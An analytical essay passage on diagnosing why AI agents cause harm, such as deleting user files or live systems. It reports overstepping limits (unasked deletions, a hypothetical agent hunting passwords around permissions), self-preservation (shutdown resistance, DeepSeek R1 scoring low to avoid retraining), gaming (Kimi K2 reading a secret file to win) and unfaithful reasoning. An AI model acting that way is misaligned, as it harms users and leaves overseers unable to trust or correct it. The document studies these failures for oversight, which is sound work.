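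The question therefore has to specify a description of the act. "Did you mean to run this command?" and "Did you mean to destroy the auditors' files?" can have different true answers, and Lindsey's method applies only to questions like the first. Even for those, a prefill is an imperfect substitute for a slip, because the word comes from another person, not from the model's own probabilities. A closer test would be to let the model sample freely and then ask it about the least likely words it produced.

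### Three studies of longer insertions

A model can easily disown a random word. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that a model might plausibly have written. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those where a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its visible answer, or in a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had been inserted, and allowed only the answers "me" and "not me".

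Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. A flag was therefore reliable evidence of an insertion, but the lack of one showed little. The detection rate also depended heavily on the prompt, and under the strongest prompting the researchers tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

In 28% of trials with a false earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference without flagging anything. When the insertion was at the start of its answer, the opposite was more common, and in 28% of trials it flagged the text as foreign but went along with it. Controlled comparisons suggest why a model might flag the text without changing course, or the reverse. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether it changed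 course.

The same researchers tested models on records of agents at work, where the answers were less trustworthy. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every session, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages. Removing the tags changed its answers, so a model that seems to recognise its own work may only be responding to leftover formatting.

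Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked Lindsey's question word for word, but about harmful text. They gave 1,085 requests from safety tests to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They started each reply with words that complied with the request, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. When these inserted words changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the reply as intended 25.3% of the time on average.

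To allow for models that say yes to everything, Nguyen and colleagues calculated a recognition gap:

Recognition gap = share of natural replies claimed − share of prefilled replies claimed

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed about 87% of its natural replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small, zero or negative gaps.

The gap seems to have come mostly from the models' training to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers removed the pattern of internal activity most closely tied to refusing, the gap fell almost to zero. Removing a random pattern also reduced it in most cases, so refusal may not be the only factor. But when the models disowned a reply, they mostly gave safety reasons, so the denial may have meant little more than that the reply was something the model shouldn't say.

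If a model disowns an output because the output is harmful, it will disown a harmful violation as readily as a harmful slip. An agent's apology therefore does little to help an investigator tell the two apart, since the investigator already knows that harm occurred.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three of the Qwen models answered no almost every time, whether the reply was prefilled or natural. Some of the same models had just answered that they did not mean the prefilled replies. The two answers are logically consistent, since people do many unintended things without interference, but answering no was false for the prefilled replies.

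*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) also used harmless inserted text, and examined where the answer comes from. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Over 50 runs, its choices were much more concentrated than those of the same model before it was trained as an assistant, which suggests that it settles on a topic before writing a word. When they began its answer with "Haggis is", the text that followed was less predictable, as though the insertion had disrupted a plan.

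The researchers also asked the model to report, at the end of its answer, whether someone else had written the beginning of that answer. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token and uses them to write later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for the user's question with those from a question that asked the model to describe haggis, but left the text unchanged. They tested five topics, chosen because the model reliably detected insertions there. Before the swap, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% to the answer that someone had inserted the opening. Afterwards, the probability was below 1% for four of the topics and 16% for the fifth. The reverse swap made the model report an insertion where there had been none.

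The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model makes the comparison when it is about to report, using what it stored earlier. This comparison did not depend on the internal measure of surprise that makes a model's writing less predictable after an odd word. A model can therefore react to an unexpected word and still fail to report it. This may help explain why Opus 4.5 so often changed course without flagging anything.

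If software condenses a long-running agent's session before anyone asks about a deletion, the agent loses the original tokens and the numbers stored for them, and can consult only a summary. If the user asks a different model, that model never had the original states. In either case, the answer is based on the record, even if it is fluent and contrite.

### Why the detection rates can't be compared

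| Study | Inserted text | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | One random word | Did you mean it? | Models usually called it an accident, but less often after an injection |
| Wang and colleagues | An argument for a harmless preference | Was any of this inserted? | Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The start of a harmful reply | Did you mean it? | Ten models claimed 25.3% as intended |
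| G. and Lindsey | A few words that fix the topic | Did someone write the beginning? | Llama-3.1-70B usually detected it on selected topics |

The small open models in the table disowned about three quarters of the insertions, while Opus 4.5 flagged a third at most, but the designs of the experiments explain this gap without any difference in self-knowledge. The open models had a very strong clue, because the inserted text led to replies that they would normally refuse to write. Opus 4.5 was judging remarks about video games, which gave it no such clue.

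The questions also differ. A model can truthfully say that it did not mean a reply without suspecting that anyone inserted it, so Nguyen and colleagues counted as detection some answers that Wang and colleagues would not have. Opus 4.5 also had to answer immediately, without reasoning, while the open models had no such restriction. The rate of false positives differed too. Qwen3-14B said it had not meant about 13% of its natural replies, while Opus 4.5 never said this of its own.

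The studies do agree that models have these abilities, but unevenly, and seldom use them unprompted. When Wang and colleagues simply asked 14 models to continue conversations containing replaced replies, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacements, and they did so rarely.

### Errors that people notice and models miss

People also detect slips more often than mistakes. In *Human Error*, Reason gave detection rates of about 86% for slips and lapses, 73% for rule-based mistakes and just over 70% for knowledge-based ones. People tend to notice a slip because the result doesn't match what they were trying to do. A mistake is harder to notice because the person gets the result they were aiming for, at least at first.

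Models often depart from this pattern and miss even simple errors in their own text, though the comparison between plan and output that Lindsey studied would give them a means of catching them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, the 14 models tested failed to correct nearly two thirds of the errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89%, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed but lacked a prompt to use it.

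Tsui suggests that the training examples are the cause, because the people who write them seldom include an error followed by a correction. Models that had learned to reason by trial and error, with rewards for correct final answers, did better. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models stopped building on their own past errors once they could reason before answering. Most current agents reason this way, so Tsui's figure probably overstates how often they miss such errors.

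Models may still be reluctant, in another way, to find fault with themselves. As Wang and colleagues note, Khullar and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models judge an action more favourably when it appears to be their own than when the same action comes from elsewhere. An agent that reviews a deletion it made may therefore judge it too leniently.

Yet Claude told Baude about the missing files before he knew. The agent that deleted 48,218 files and the one that emptied a live database through Prisma also reported the damage themselves. Agents have an advantage over the models in Tsui's experiment because the agents' tools return results. It is hard to overlook an empty folder that should contain a year of notes, whatever kind of error emptied it. This makes agents better at noticing damage than the error that led to it, and by the time they notice the damage, it may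 be too late.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an action

An agent's reasoning before it acts seems to be better evidence of what it meant to do than an apology afterward, because the agent writes it before anyone complains and it can influence the command that follows. But the reasoning may leave out other influences. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

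A model's stated reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Nguyen and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 as a warning about this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and justified their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or added errors to it. The final answer usually changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, where it was largely independent of the stated reasoning.

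Models trained specifically to reason have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may mention such hints more often.

A model's explanation of what it did can be wrong even when it has no reason to deceive. In earlier research that Lindsey mentions, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method people learn at school, carrying the one. Its internal activity instead showed one process estimating the rough size of the total and another working out the last digit.

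There is also good evidence that reasoning influences what models do. When Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning that argued against one of Opus 4.5's preferences, the model returned to that preference in 48.6% of cases, so about half the time it followed an argument that it had not written and would not normally accept. Anthropic does not let users edit the model's real reasoning, so the researchers put theirs in the visible reply, which may have weakened or strengthened the effect. Reasoning matters most when a model can't do the task without it, as with the long sums that Sinha and colleagues set.

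Choosing whether to delete a folder takes no long calculation, so an agent could be swayed by something it never writes down. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent considered an order to keep a folder and overrode it. Suppose also that agents which do this mention it in their reasoning 25% of the time, and that agents which don't never mention it. If the reasoning says nothing about the order, the chance of an override becomes:

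(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

Silence barely changes the investigator's estimate. But if the agent wrote that the user wanted the folder kept and that it would delete the folder anyway, the estimate should rise close to 100%. The 25% figure comes from the experiment with hints, and the rate may be quite different for overridden orders. Silence will still be weaker evidence than an admission as long as agents leave out much of what influences them and seldom make false admissions before acting.

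### How much weight an apology can bear

Siyuan Song and colleagues have proposed a strict standard for introspection, which Lindsey finds more compelling than the alternatives. A system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation. By that standard, most of what Claude told Baude was not introspection, though much of it was useful.

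| What Claude told Baude | What it could be based on | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The syllabus and notes are gone | A listing of the folder | Very far, and Baude could check |
| Claude deleted them | The record of its commands | Far, if that record was still in its context |
| It did not mean to | The task, and possibly its earlier internal states | Fairly far, mainly because deleting notes does nothing to correct page numbers |
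| It was careless | A judgement made afterwards | Not far without the command and the reasoning before it |

We should believe that Claude did not set out to destroy the notes, because Baude's request gave it no reason to. We would believe this even if Claude had written nothing afterward. Its statement about carelessness would be informative if Claude wrote such things only when it had skipped a check, but the experiments give no reason to think it does. Models claim other people's words as their own, disown text because it is harmful, and change their answers when the question changes.

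The same applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked, since Lemkin had already accused it of breaking a rule. A neutral request, such as asking the agent to list the commands it ran and what it expected each to do, at least doesn't suggest the answer.

An explanation can still be useful if it leads to something people can check. The PocketOS agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test system, which was specific enough for Crane to compare with the task he had set and the files the agent had read. Baude has nothing similar to check "carelessness" against.

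## How to diagnose an error and choose a fix

An investigator who can't rely on an agent's account of an error can run the agent again and change one thing at a time. Aditya and Gerson used this method in *Why Did My Model Do That?* to distinguish models with bad motives from confused ones. They found that reading a model's reasoning was a good way to come up with explanations, and that changing the prompt or environment was by far the best way to test them.

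The first step below is to save the record of the original run, since every later step depends on it. All reruns should use a copy of the disk, so that a repeated error does no damage.

1. Save the log, the settings and a snapshot of the disk. The log needs the exact text the model could read at each step, the text it wrote and the command the computer ran. If the computer ran something other than what the model wrote, the fault is in the software between them. If the disk changed between the agent's last check and its command, the loss may be an accident.
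2. Replay the step on a server that works correctly. With the same model, text and settings, the probabilities should be almost identical to the original ones. A large difference indicates a malfunction, and a match rules one out for that step.
3. Rerun the step many times at the original temperature. The share of runs that repeat the act is the baseline for every later test. Like error-incoherence, it doesn't reveal whether the agent meant to do it.
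4. Put any lost instruction back just before the act. If the act stops, the agent probably had a lapse. If it continues at the same rate, the loss of that instruction wasn't the cause.
5. Supply any fact that the agent lacked or had wrong. If the act stops, it was probably a mistake based on a false belief. If it continues, the agent didn't need that belief to go wrong.
6. State the rule plainly, including which instruction comes first if two conflict. If the act stops, the agent had probably misread its instructions, which is also a mistake. If it continues, a violation or a recurring slip becomes more likely.
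7. Vary the incentive, for example by making the forbidden act less useful. If the agent then does it less often, it was probably acting for that benefit. If the rate stays the same, a slip is more likely.

Few outsiders can do all of this. A customer who uses a model over the internet often can't choose the server or see the probabilities. Aditya and Gerson worked with models whose weights anyone can download, because these allow a wider range of tests.

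### Eight deletions in 100 runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space and to leave the folder clients-b alone. After 240 steps, the harness condenses the session. At step 251, the agent writes that clients-b is old and that the archive probably has a copy. It then deletes the folder, but the archive has no copy.

The log is consistent with two explanations. The condensed session no longer contains the user's instruction, so the agent may have had a lapse. The agent also had a false belief about the archive, so the deletion may have been a mistake. The agent wasn't overriding the instruction at step 251, because it could no longer read it.

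The investigator finds that the computer ran the command exactly as the model wrote it, that nothing in the folder had changed since the agent looked, and that a second server gives the same probabilities. This makes an accident or a malfunction very unlikely. The investigator then restarts the agent from step 250, before it wrote anything about the archive, 100 times in each of four conditions:

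| What the investigator adds at step 250 | Runs that delete clients-b, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 9 |
| The fact that the archive has no copy of clients-b | 7 |
| The user's instruction to leave clients-b alone | 0 |

The most likely explanation is a lapse, because restoring the instruction stopped the deletions and correcting the belief about the archive made little difference. The investigator needs both results, since an order to keep clients-b would also stop an agent that was deleting it out of a false belief. The irrelevant sentence is a control, in case any interruption makes the agent reconsider.

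The lapse explains why the agent might delete clients-b, and random sampling explains why it did so on only eight of the 100 runs. On the other 92, it freed space elsewhere.

The last two steps would matter more if the instruction had still been in the context. Suppose the user had also told the agent to free 50 gigabytes "whatever it takes", and the agent had assumed that this took priority over keeping clients-b. The investigator could test for this assumption by telling the agent that the opposite is true. If the deletions continued, the investigator could then give it a disk with plenty of other large folders to delete. An agent that had been overriding the order to reach its target would no longer need to delete clients-b, but one that had been writing the wrong folder name by a slip would probably still delete it.

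### What small samples can't show

If restoring the instruction had no effect, the chance that all eight deletions would fall in the group without it is about 1 in 300, so the difference is probably real. But the agent might still delete the folder occasionally, even though it didn't in these 100 runs. If the true rate were 3%, there would be no deletions in 100 runs about 5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that did this job 1,000 times a year would wrongly delete about 30 folders.

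The experiment is also too small to show whether correcting the belief about the archive helped a little. With 7 deletions in 100 runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. The investigator would need about 550 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%.

Ten runs are too few to test a fix for an error this rare. An agent that deletes the folder in 8% of runs has a 43% chance of getting through ten runs without deleting it. If someone adds a reminder and then sees no deletions in ten runs, that is little evidence that the reminder worked.

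A single successful rerun is even weaker evidence. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failures that agents tended to repeat when doing office work for a simulated online shop. When they restarted these runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. To avoid crediting a repair with a chance success, they compared each repair with a restart from the same step that repeated the agent's original action.

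A larger sample can't fix a badly designed test. Aditya and Gerson write that they rarely got a change right on the first try, because the model interpreted it differently than they intended or because the change had side effects. One cause can also hide the effect of another. In one of their experiments, they asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose product helped a government track an ethnic minority, and the model often added a warning to the investors. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it reduced the warnings once the researchers had removed several other reasons for giving them. Similarly, the agent's belief about the archive might matter if the agent had fewer other reasons to choose clients-b.

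### Three failures behind inconsistent errors

One reply to the "Hot Mess" study proposed that its measure of incoherence combines three different failures, and suggested a test for each:

| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | The agent had the crucial information earlier, but it no longer affects what the agent does | Put the information back just before the decision |
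| Failure to seek information | The agent could have found the danger with one search or question, but didn't look | Give it a tool or a prompt for requesting more information before a risky act |
| Wrong values | The agent understood the situation and did the harmful thing anyway | See whether the failure survives both of the other tests |

Lost context is roughly a lapse, and failing to seek information is a planning error in which the system acts without making a worthwhile check. The proposal's author predicted that lost context would explain most of the incoherence, especially in long runs, and that wrong values would explain the least. If so, much work on models' values addresses the least common of the three causes.

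The author reported no results and invited others to try the tests. Nobody seems to have run all three on the failures in the "Hot Mess" study, but two other experiments each come close to one of them. Serval's reminders, which stopped a small model from losing count, resemble the test for lost context. Canale and Soulis's experiment resembles the test for failure to seek information. Some of their repairs made the agent read a document, page or order it had skipped, and these raised its success rate by an average of 41 points. In 17 of the 33 failures on tasks with images, the agent had never opened an image, and these failures were easier to repair than those where it had.

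The test for wrong values is the weakest, because it works by elimination. An unlucky draw, a corrupted server and a bad rule about quotation marks could all cause errors that survive the other two tests, and none of them involves bad values. An investigator should also look for positive evidence, such as reasoning in which the agent notes an order and decides not to follow it.

### Misread instructions and hidden motives

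Some behaviour looks like a violation until someone clarifies the instructions. In an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, some models appeared to resist being shut down before they had finished a task. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers followed up on this result. They suspected that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which came first.

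When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, all three models they tested complied on every run. The models also complied when the shutdown came after the task and so didn't conflict with it. The researchers concluded that the original behaviour was better evidence of "accident risk" than of misalignment, because neither the user nor the model had intended any harm. In the narrower sense of "accident", the behaviour was a mistake rather than an accident, because the models acted on a wrong reading of what the user wanted.

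The researchers didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and they warned that the behaviour might return in a different setting. Some readers objected that a model might see shutdown as an obstacle to its goal and still obey a clear order because the order matters more to it. This is a fair objection to any test that works by clarifying a rule, since the test shows that the agent will follow the rule when it is clear, but not what the agent would do in a situation the rule doesn't mention. In further trials on thirteen models, an explicit instruction didn't always remove the behaviour (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*).

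Gerson and Aditya give a similar example in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*. DeepSeek R1 took an easy arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would prevent its release and lead to further training to remove its skills. It scored 50% or less on about 60% of runs, which looked like self-protection. But its reasoning showed that it was unsure whether the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made clear that the user didn't, the rate fell to about 4%, although the same penalty applied. The revised instructions also mentioned the penalty less prominently, which may explain part of the drop.

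Varying the incentive can also provide evidence that an error was not a random slip. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a game in which a model had to find a secret number using hints that were right only 70% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated on 76.8% of runs by reading the number from a file. It rarely cheated when the hints were always right and it could win honestly, which suggests that it was cheating to win.

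The same approach can check the reasons that a model gives. Kimi K2.5 gave partly ethical reasons for its warnings about the surveillance company, and removing the ethical content reduced the warnings from 65% of runs to 35%. But the model warned the company's board on 88% of runs and its landlords on only 11%. A purely ethical objection should have produced more similar rates. Whether the reader had money at stake also seems to have influenced the warnings, which an investigator might have missed by reading only the model's explanations.

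### How well software finds the faulty step

An investigator may spend longer finding the step to test than testing it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs of agents that answer questions by searching the web. Seven experts each spent over 300 hours checking the runs for errors.

Software can do some of the diagnosis, but not reliably. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) gave models 148 logs that contained 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the type and location of an error only 11% of the time. Wang and colleagues did better with a system that lists the claims an agent relied on and checks each against the evidence in the agent's log. In a test on 1,000 of their runs, the best version found the first error 24.1% of the time, and only 12% on the harder runs.

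They also found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs, so an investigator who spots an error in a log can't assume that it caused the harm.

*Diagnosing with Insights* introduces AgentScope, a tool that turns the log into a graph and checks it for specific failures, such as an action that contradicts the reasoning before it. The researchers tested it on 303 runs in which they had planted a fault. The paper reports that AgentScope found the exact step in 28% to 35% of them, depending on the model it used, while models that just read the whole log found it in less than 4%. AgentScope's answers included the right type of failure 42% to 46% of the time.

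On runs where people had marked the first error, AgentScope found the exact step 22% to 38% of the time, and simpler methods sometimes matched it. AgentScope's accuracy was low partly because it looks for the error that did most to ruin the result, which can also be called "the faulty step" but may come later than the first error.

Canale and Soulis avoid this dispute by scoring the repair. They showed a model the whole log of a failed run and asked it to replace one action. The original agent then continued by itself. Across 13 recent models, the replacements raised the success rate by 32 to 51 points over a restart that repeated the original action. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, but the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. Of the 62 failures, there were five that no model could repair.

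A successful repair doesn't show which type of error occurred, because making an agent reread an order could correct either a lapse or a false belief. It doesn't always show the cause either, because a good action late in a run can make up for an earlier error. When one of the models diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. These tools can suggest where to start testing but can't replace the tests.

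### How researchers built their lists of failures

The major classifications of 2025 and 2026 differ in what they count and who applied the labels. In *Aegis*, for example, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) marked the first part of each task that an agent failed to complete and ignored errors that the agent corrected by itself.

| Source | Material | How the researchers labelled it | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
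| Deshpande and colleagues | 148 runs with 841 errors | Four people with experience of software and logs marked the errors | Reasoning, planning and execution, each with subtypes |
| Song and colleagues | 142 failed runs | The researchers marked the first failure in each run | 6 types |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,790 runs | Models proposed errors and experts checked them | 18 types in 6 families |
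| *Diagnosing with Insights* | 303 runs | The researchers planted the errors | 10 types |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | 397 records from research and 1,196 episodes from GitHub | One person labelled them, with a model as a second reviewer | 65 types in 16 families |

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* also attributes each failure to the agent, its surroundings or both. To check consistency, two people independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.71 on this attribution and 0.65 on the specific type of failure. Trained people can therefore disagree about the type even when they read the same record.

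Most of these lists describe what is visible in a log, which is often the only evidence available, and none divides errors into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 programming sessions, uses the label "context loss" whether an agent "genuinely forgot or chose not to consult prior turns". This rule is sensible for counting failures, but it puts lapses in the same category as decisions not to check earlier turns.

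*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) comes closer to separating violations from other errors. Its method is to read the agent's reasoning to see whether the agent planned the harm or caused it by mistake while doing something harmless. Since agents leave much of what influences them out of their reasoning, this probably misses some planned harms.

### Which fix suits which error

| Fix | What it can reduce | What it leaves untouched |
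|---|---|---|
| Repairing the hardware or serving software | Malfunctions, and lapses that a bug in the harness causes | Slips, mistakes and violations by a model that runs correctly |
| Lowering the temperature, or voting among several samples | Slips that come from improbable tokens | Mistakes, lapses and violations that the agent repeats on most runs |
| Asking for confirmation before an irreversible act | Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations that the reviewer notices | Changes in the world after the approval, and false beliefs that the reviewer shares |
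| Making instructions durable, so that the harness restores them whenever it condenses the session | Lapses | Slips, false beliefs, malfunctions and violations |
| Giving better information, such as clear folder labels and warnings from tools | Mistakes | Slips, malfunctions and violations, and lapses in which an instruction disappears |
| Retraining | Bad rules, strong habits, wrong aims and a tendency to break rules | Malfunctions, changes in the world and false beliefs about one user's files |

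The wrong fix can make an error happen more often. If the wrong folder is already the model's most likely choice, for example, lowering the temperature makes the model choose it more consistently. In the incident with eight deletions, a lower temperature might have reduced the error rate, but the agent would still have lost its instruction, and clients-b might have become its most likely choice in the next session.

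How well voting works also depends on the point at which the agent samples. If it has already concluded that it should delete clients-b, three samples of the next command will probably all delete clients-b. Three complete runs from an earlier point would be more likely to differ, but they take more compute, and each needs its own copy of the disk.

Canale and Soulis's experiment provides some evidence about confirmation. A second model reviewed every refund, cancellation, email and other irreversible action before it happened. The reviewer didn't know whether the run would fail, and it could replace one action. On the 62 runs that were heading for failure, the best of the five reviewers raised the success rate by 45.5 points and the worst by 30.6. Four of the five interfered with no more than 3 of the 25 runs that were going well.

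The reviewers intervened on nearly every failing run, so noticing trouble wasn't the main difficulty. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened on all 62 but was the least effective. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, and the agent could still go wrong afterwards. It did much better when it could see the completed run. A confirmation step therefore works best when the reviewer sees the risky action and knows what to do instead. The experiment used model reviewers, so it didn't test how well a tired person would do after approving 200 harmless commands.

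Changing the software around a model can improve its results without changing the model itself. Song and colleagues had this software take over some of an agent's calculations and rule checks, and gave the agent a wider view of its data. They designed these changes on one set of tasks and tested them on another, where average success rates rose by between 6.7% and 12.5%. They found no such direct change for one of their six types of failure, in which the agent doesn't follow the user's instructions.

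### Limits on permissions and backups

Some protections work without a diagnosis. If an agent's account can't delete clients-b, the folder survives a wrong letter, a forgotten instruction, a false belief or a deliberate breach. A backup the agent can't reach also allows recovery from a disk fault or a change in the folder at the wrong moment.

Backups arguably make it less urgent to classify the error. Suppose an agent deletes the folder clients-b on 8% of runs, and each deletion loses the user 20 hours of work. The average loss is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 hours per run. If the investigator correctly identifies the lapse and restores the instruction, the agent could still delete the folder on 3% of runs, for an average loss of 0.6 hours. An hourly backup that takes no time to restore limits each loss to one hour of work, so the average falls to at most 0.08 hours, even if nobody finds out why the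 agent deletes the folder.

It therefore makes sense to limit the damage before investigating. A company that has lost its only copy of a database has to work out quickly whether the agent will cause another loss. If the company had a tested backup and had given the agent narrower permissions, it could take the time to run 550 trials instead of ten.

The argument is weaker when nobody can undo the harm, since a backup can't recall an email, a payment or a leaked password. Restricting permissions also limits the useful work an agent can do, because an agent that can't delete anything can't clean a disk. Someone has to decide which folders it may touch, and that person can make mistakes too, as Crane did with the PocketOS token.

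The type of error also affects how far a limit can be trusted. If an agent writes the wrong folder name by a slip, it will get an error message and probably correct itself. But an agent that has decided to finish the job despite an order may look for a way around the limit, such as a password in an unrelated file. If the log shows that the agent searched for one after the system refused its command, the investigator should not rely on the limit, and should revoke the agent's access until the tests are complete.

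## Who is to blame when an agent causes harm

In December 2025 Amazon's AI programming agent, Kiro, had to fix a fault in one of the company's cloud services. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that it chose to delete the live system and rebuild it without asking anyone. The outage lasted 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed it to "user error", because an engineer had overly broad permissions.

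If that account is right, Kiro carried out a bad plan, so the error was a mistake rather than a slip or an accident. But we can't tell from this whether Kiro, the engineer or anyone else at Amazon deserves blame, or who should compensate the customers. These questions can have different answers. An insurer may pay for a crash that was the driver's fault, and a parent may pay when a toddler too young to deserve blame breaks a window.

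### What "it was an accident" excuses

Amaya, in *Agency and Mistakes*, compares two ways of rejecting a charge of making a mistake. People who say "I didn't know" or "it was too hard for me" deny that they fell below a reasonable standard, while those who say "it was an accident" or "it was just bad luck" deny that what happened was an exercise of their agency at all. The man in Austin's second story can say that he shot his neighbour's donkey by accident, because the animals moved as he fired.

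Someone who slips can't honestly deny that the wrong action was their own. Amaya adds that calling something a slip doesn't excuse it or even make it less serious. Mehserle drew his gun without meaning to, and the court still convicted him.

A person who acted on a false belief can plead ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls. John seems blameless, unless he should have known what the button did or where Mary was. Most philosophers think ignorance doesn't excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant.

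| What went wrong | Is "it was an accident" true in the narrow sense? | What a person may still be to blame for |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Yes | Taking an avoidable risk beforehand |
| Slip | No, because the person did it, though against their own plan | Not paying enough attention |
| Lapse | No, because remembering was up to the person | Forgetting something important, or not setting a reminder |
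| Mistake | No, because the action went as planned | Believing something they should have checked |
| Violation | No, because the person chose to break the rule | The breach, unless the rule was unworkable |

Philosophers disagree about the second and third rows. On a common view, people deserve moral blame only if their actions show ill will or too little concern for others. Amaya and the philosopher John Doris argue against this view. They think that people sometimes break moral rules through errors of performance, which need not reflect a moral defect or provide an excuse, and that it is often reasonable to hold people responsible for these errors.

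Clarke defends a similar position in *Accounting for Failure* with the example of a father who means to drop his baby at a new child-care centre on his way to work. The baby sleeps quietly in the back while he thinks about his morning lecture, as usual. He drives straight to campus and leaves her in the hot car. He loves his daughter and never preferred getting to work over dropping her off. Clarke thinks he is still to blame, because he failed to do something easy that he was able to do, and because he wronged the child. Fatigue, illness or interference could at least partly excuse such a failure, but none was present here.

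Julie Tannenbaum, whose view Clarke discusses, holds that such a parent fails to meet an obligation but does nothing wrong and isn't blameworthy. The parent may owe some reparation and should feel bad, but not guilty. Clarke replies that this assumes an action can be wrong only if some earlier fault in the person explains it, which is the point in dispute. I think Clarke's reply is fair, but it doesn't prove his own view. Both agree that the parent meant no harm and that the action calls for a response, but they disagree about whether that response should include blame.

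### Whether the agent can deserve blame

If blame requires ill will, an agent that cares about nothing can't deserve it. Clarke's view might seem to make it easier for a machine to deserve blame, because an agent that deletes the right folder on 197 runs in 200 is evidently able to do so, and on the other three it fails at something easy.

But the capacities Clarke has in mind go well beyond getting a task right, and include weighing reasons, resisting temptation and organising one's conduct over time. People's understanding of these capacities is central to how they see themselves. The blame he describes can also include guilt, anger and resentment. A model may apologise for its carelessness without feeling guilt.

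Medsker and Virmani argue that the word "autonomous" causes confusion here. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step. In Kant's philosophy, a person is autonomous if they can give themselves moral principles and act on them. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. They also argue that a company that attributes a failure to a system's "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and deployed it.

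They assert this more than argue for it, but there is no good evidence that current agents deserve blame. We can retrain an agent that deletes folders, or stop using it, without thinking that it deserves either. It can slip or make a mistake without deserving blame, since "slip" and "mistake" describe how an action went wrong, not what the agent deserves.

If the agent can't deserve blame, it doesn't need an excuse. The type of error still matters because it affects which excuses the people around the agent can use.

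### Reason's test of culpability

Safety researchers have a method for deciding when to blame a worker. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, objected to a 1978 ruling by the English judge Lord Denning, who held that in some jobs a single failure to meet the required standard can justify dismissal. Reason pointed out that because everyone errs, this would eventually mean sacking every pilot and control-room operator. But he also opposed a complete amnesty, because a few people are reckless or malicious.

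His alternative is a series of questions about each unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage and a matter for the courts.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or unauthorised drugs?
3. Was the person knowingly breaking a safety procedure? If so, was the procedure available, correct and workable?
4. Would someone else with similar training and experience probably have done the same?
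5. If not, did the organisation train or select the person badly?
6. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

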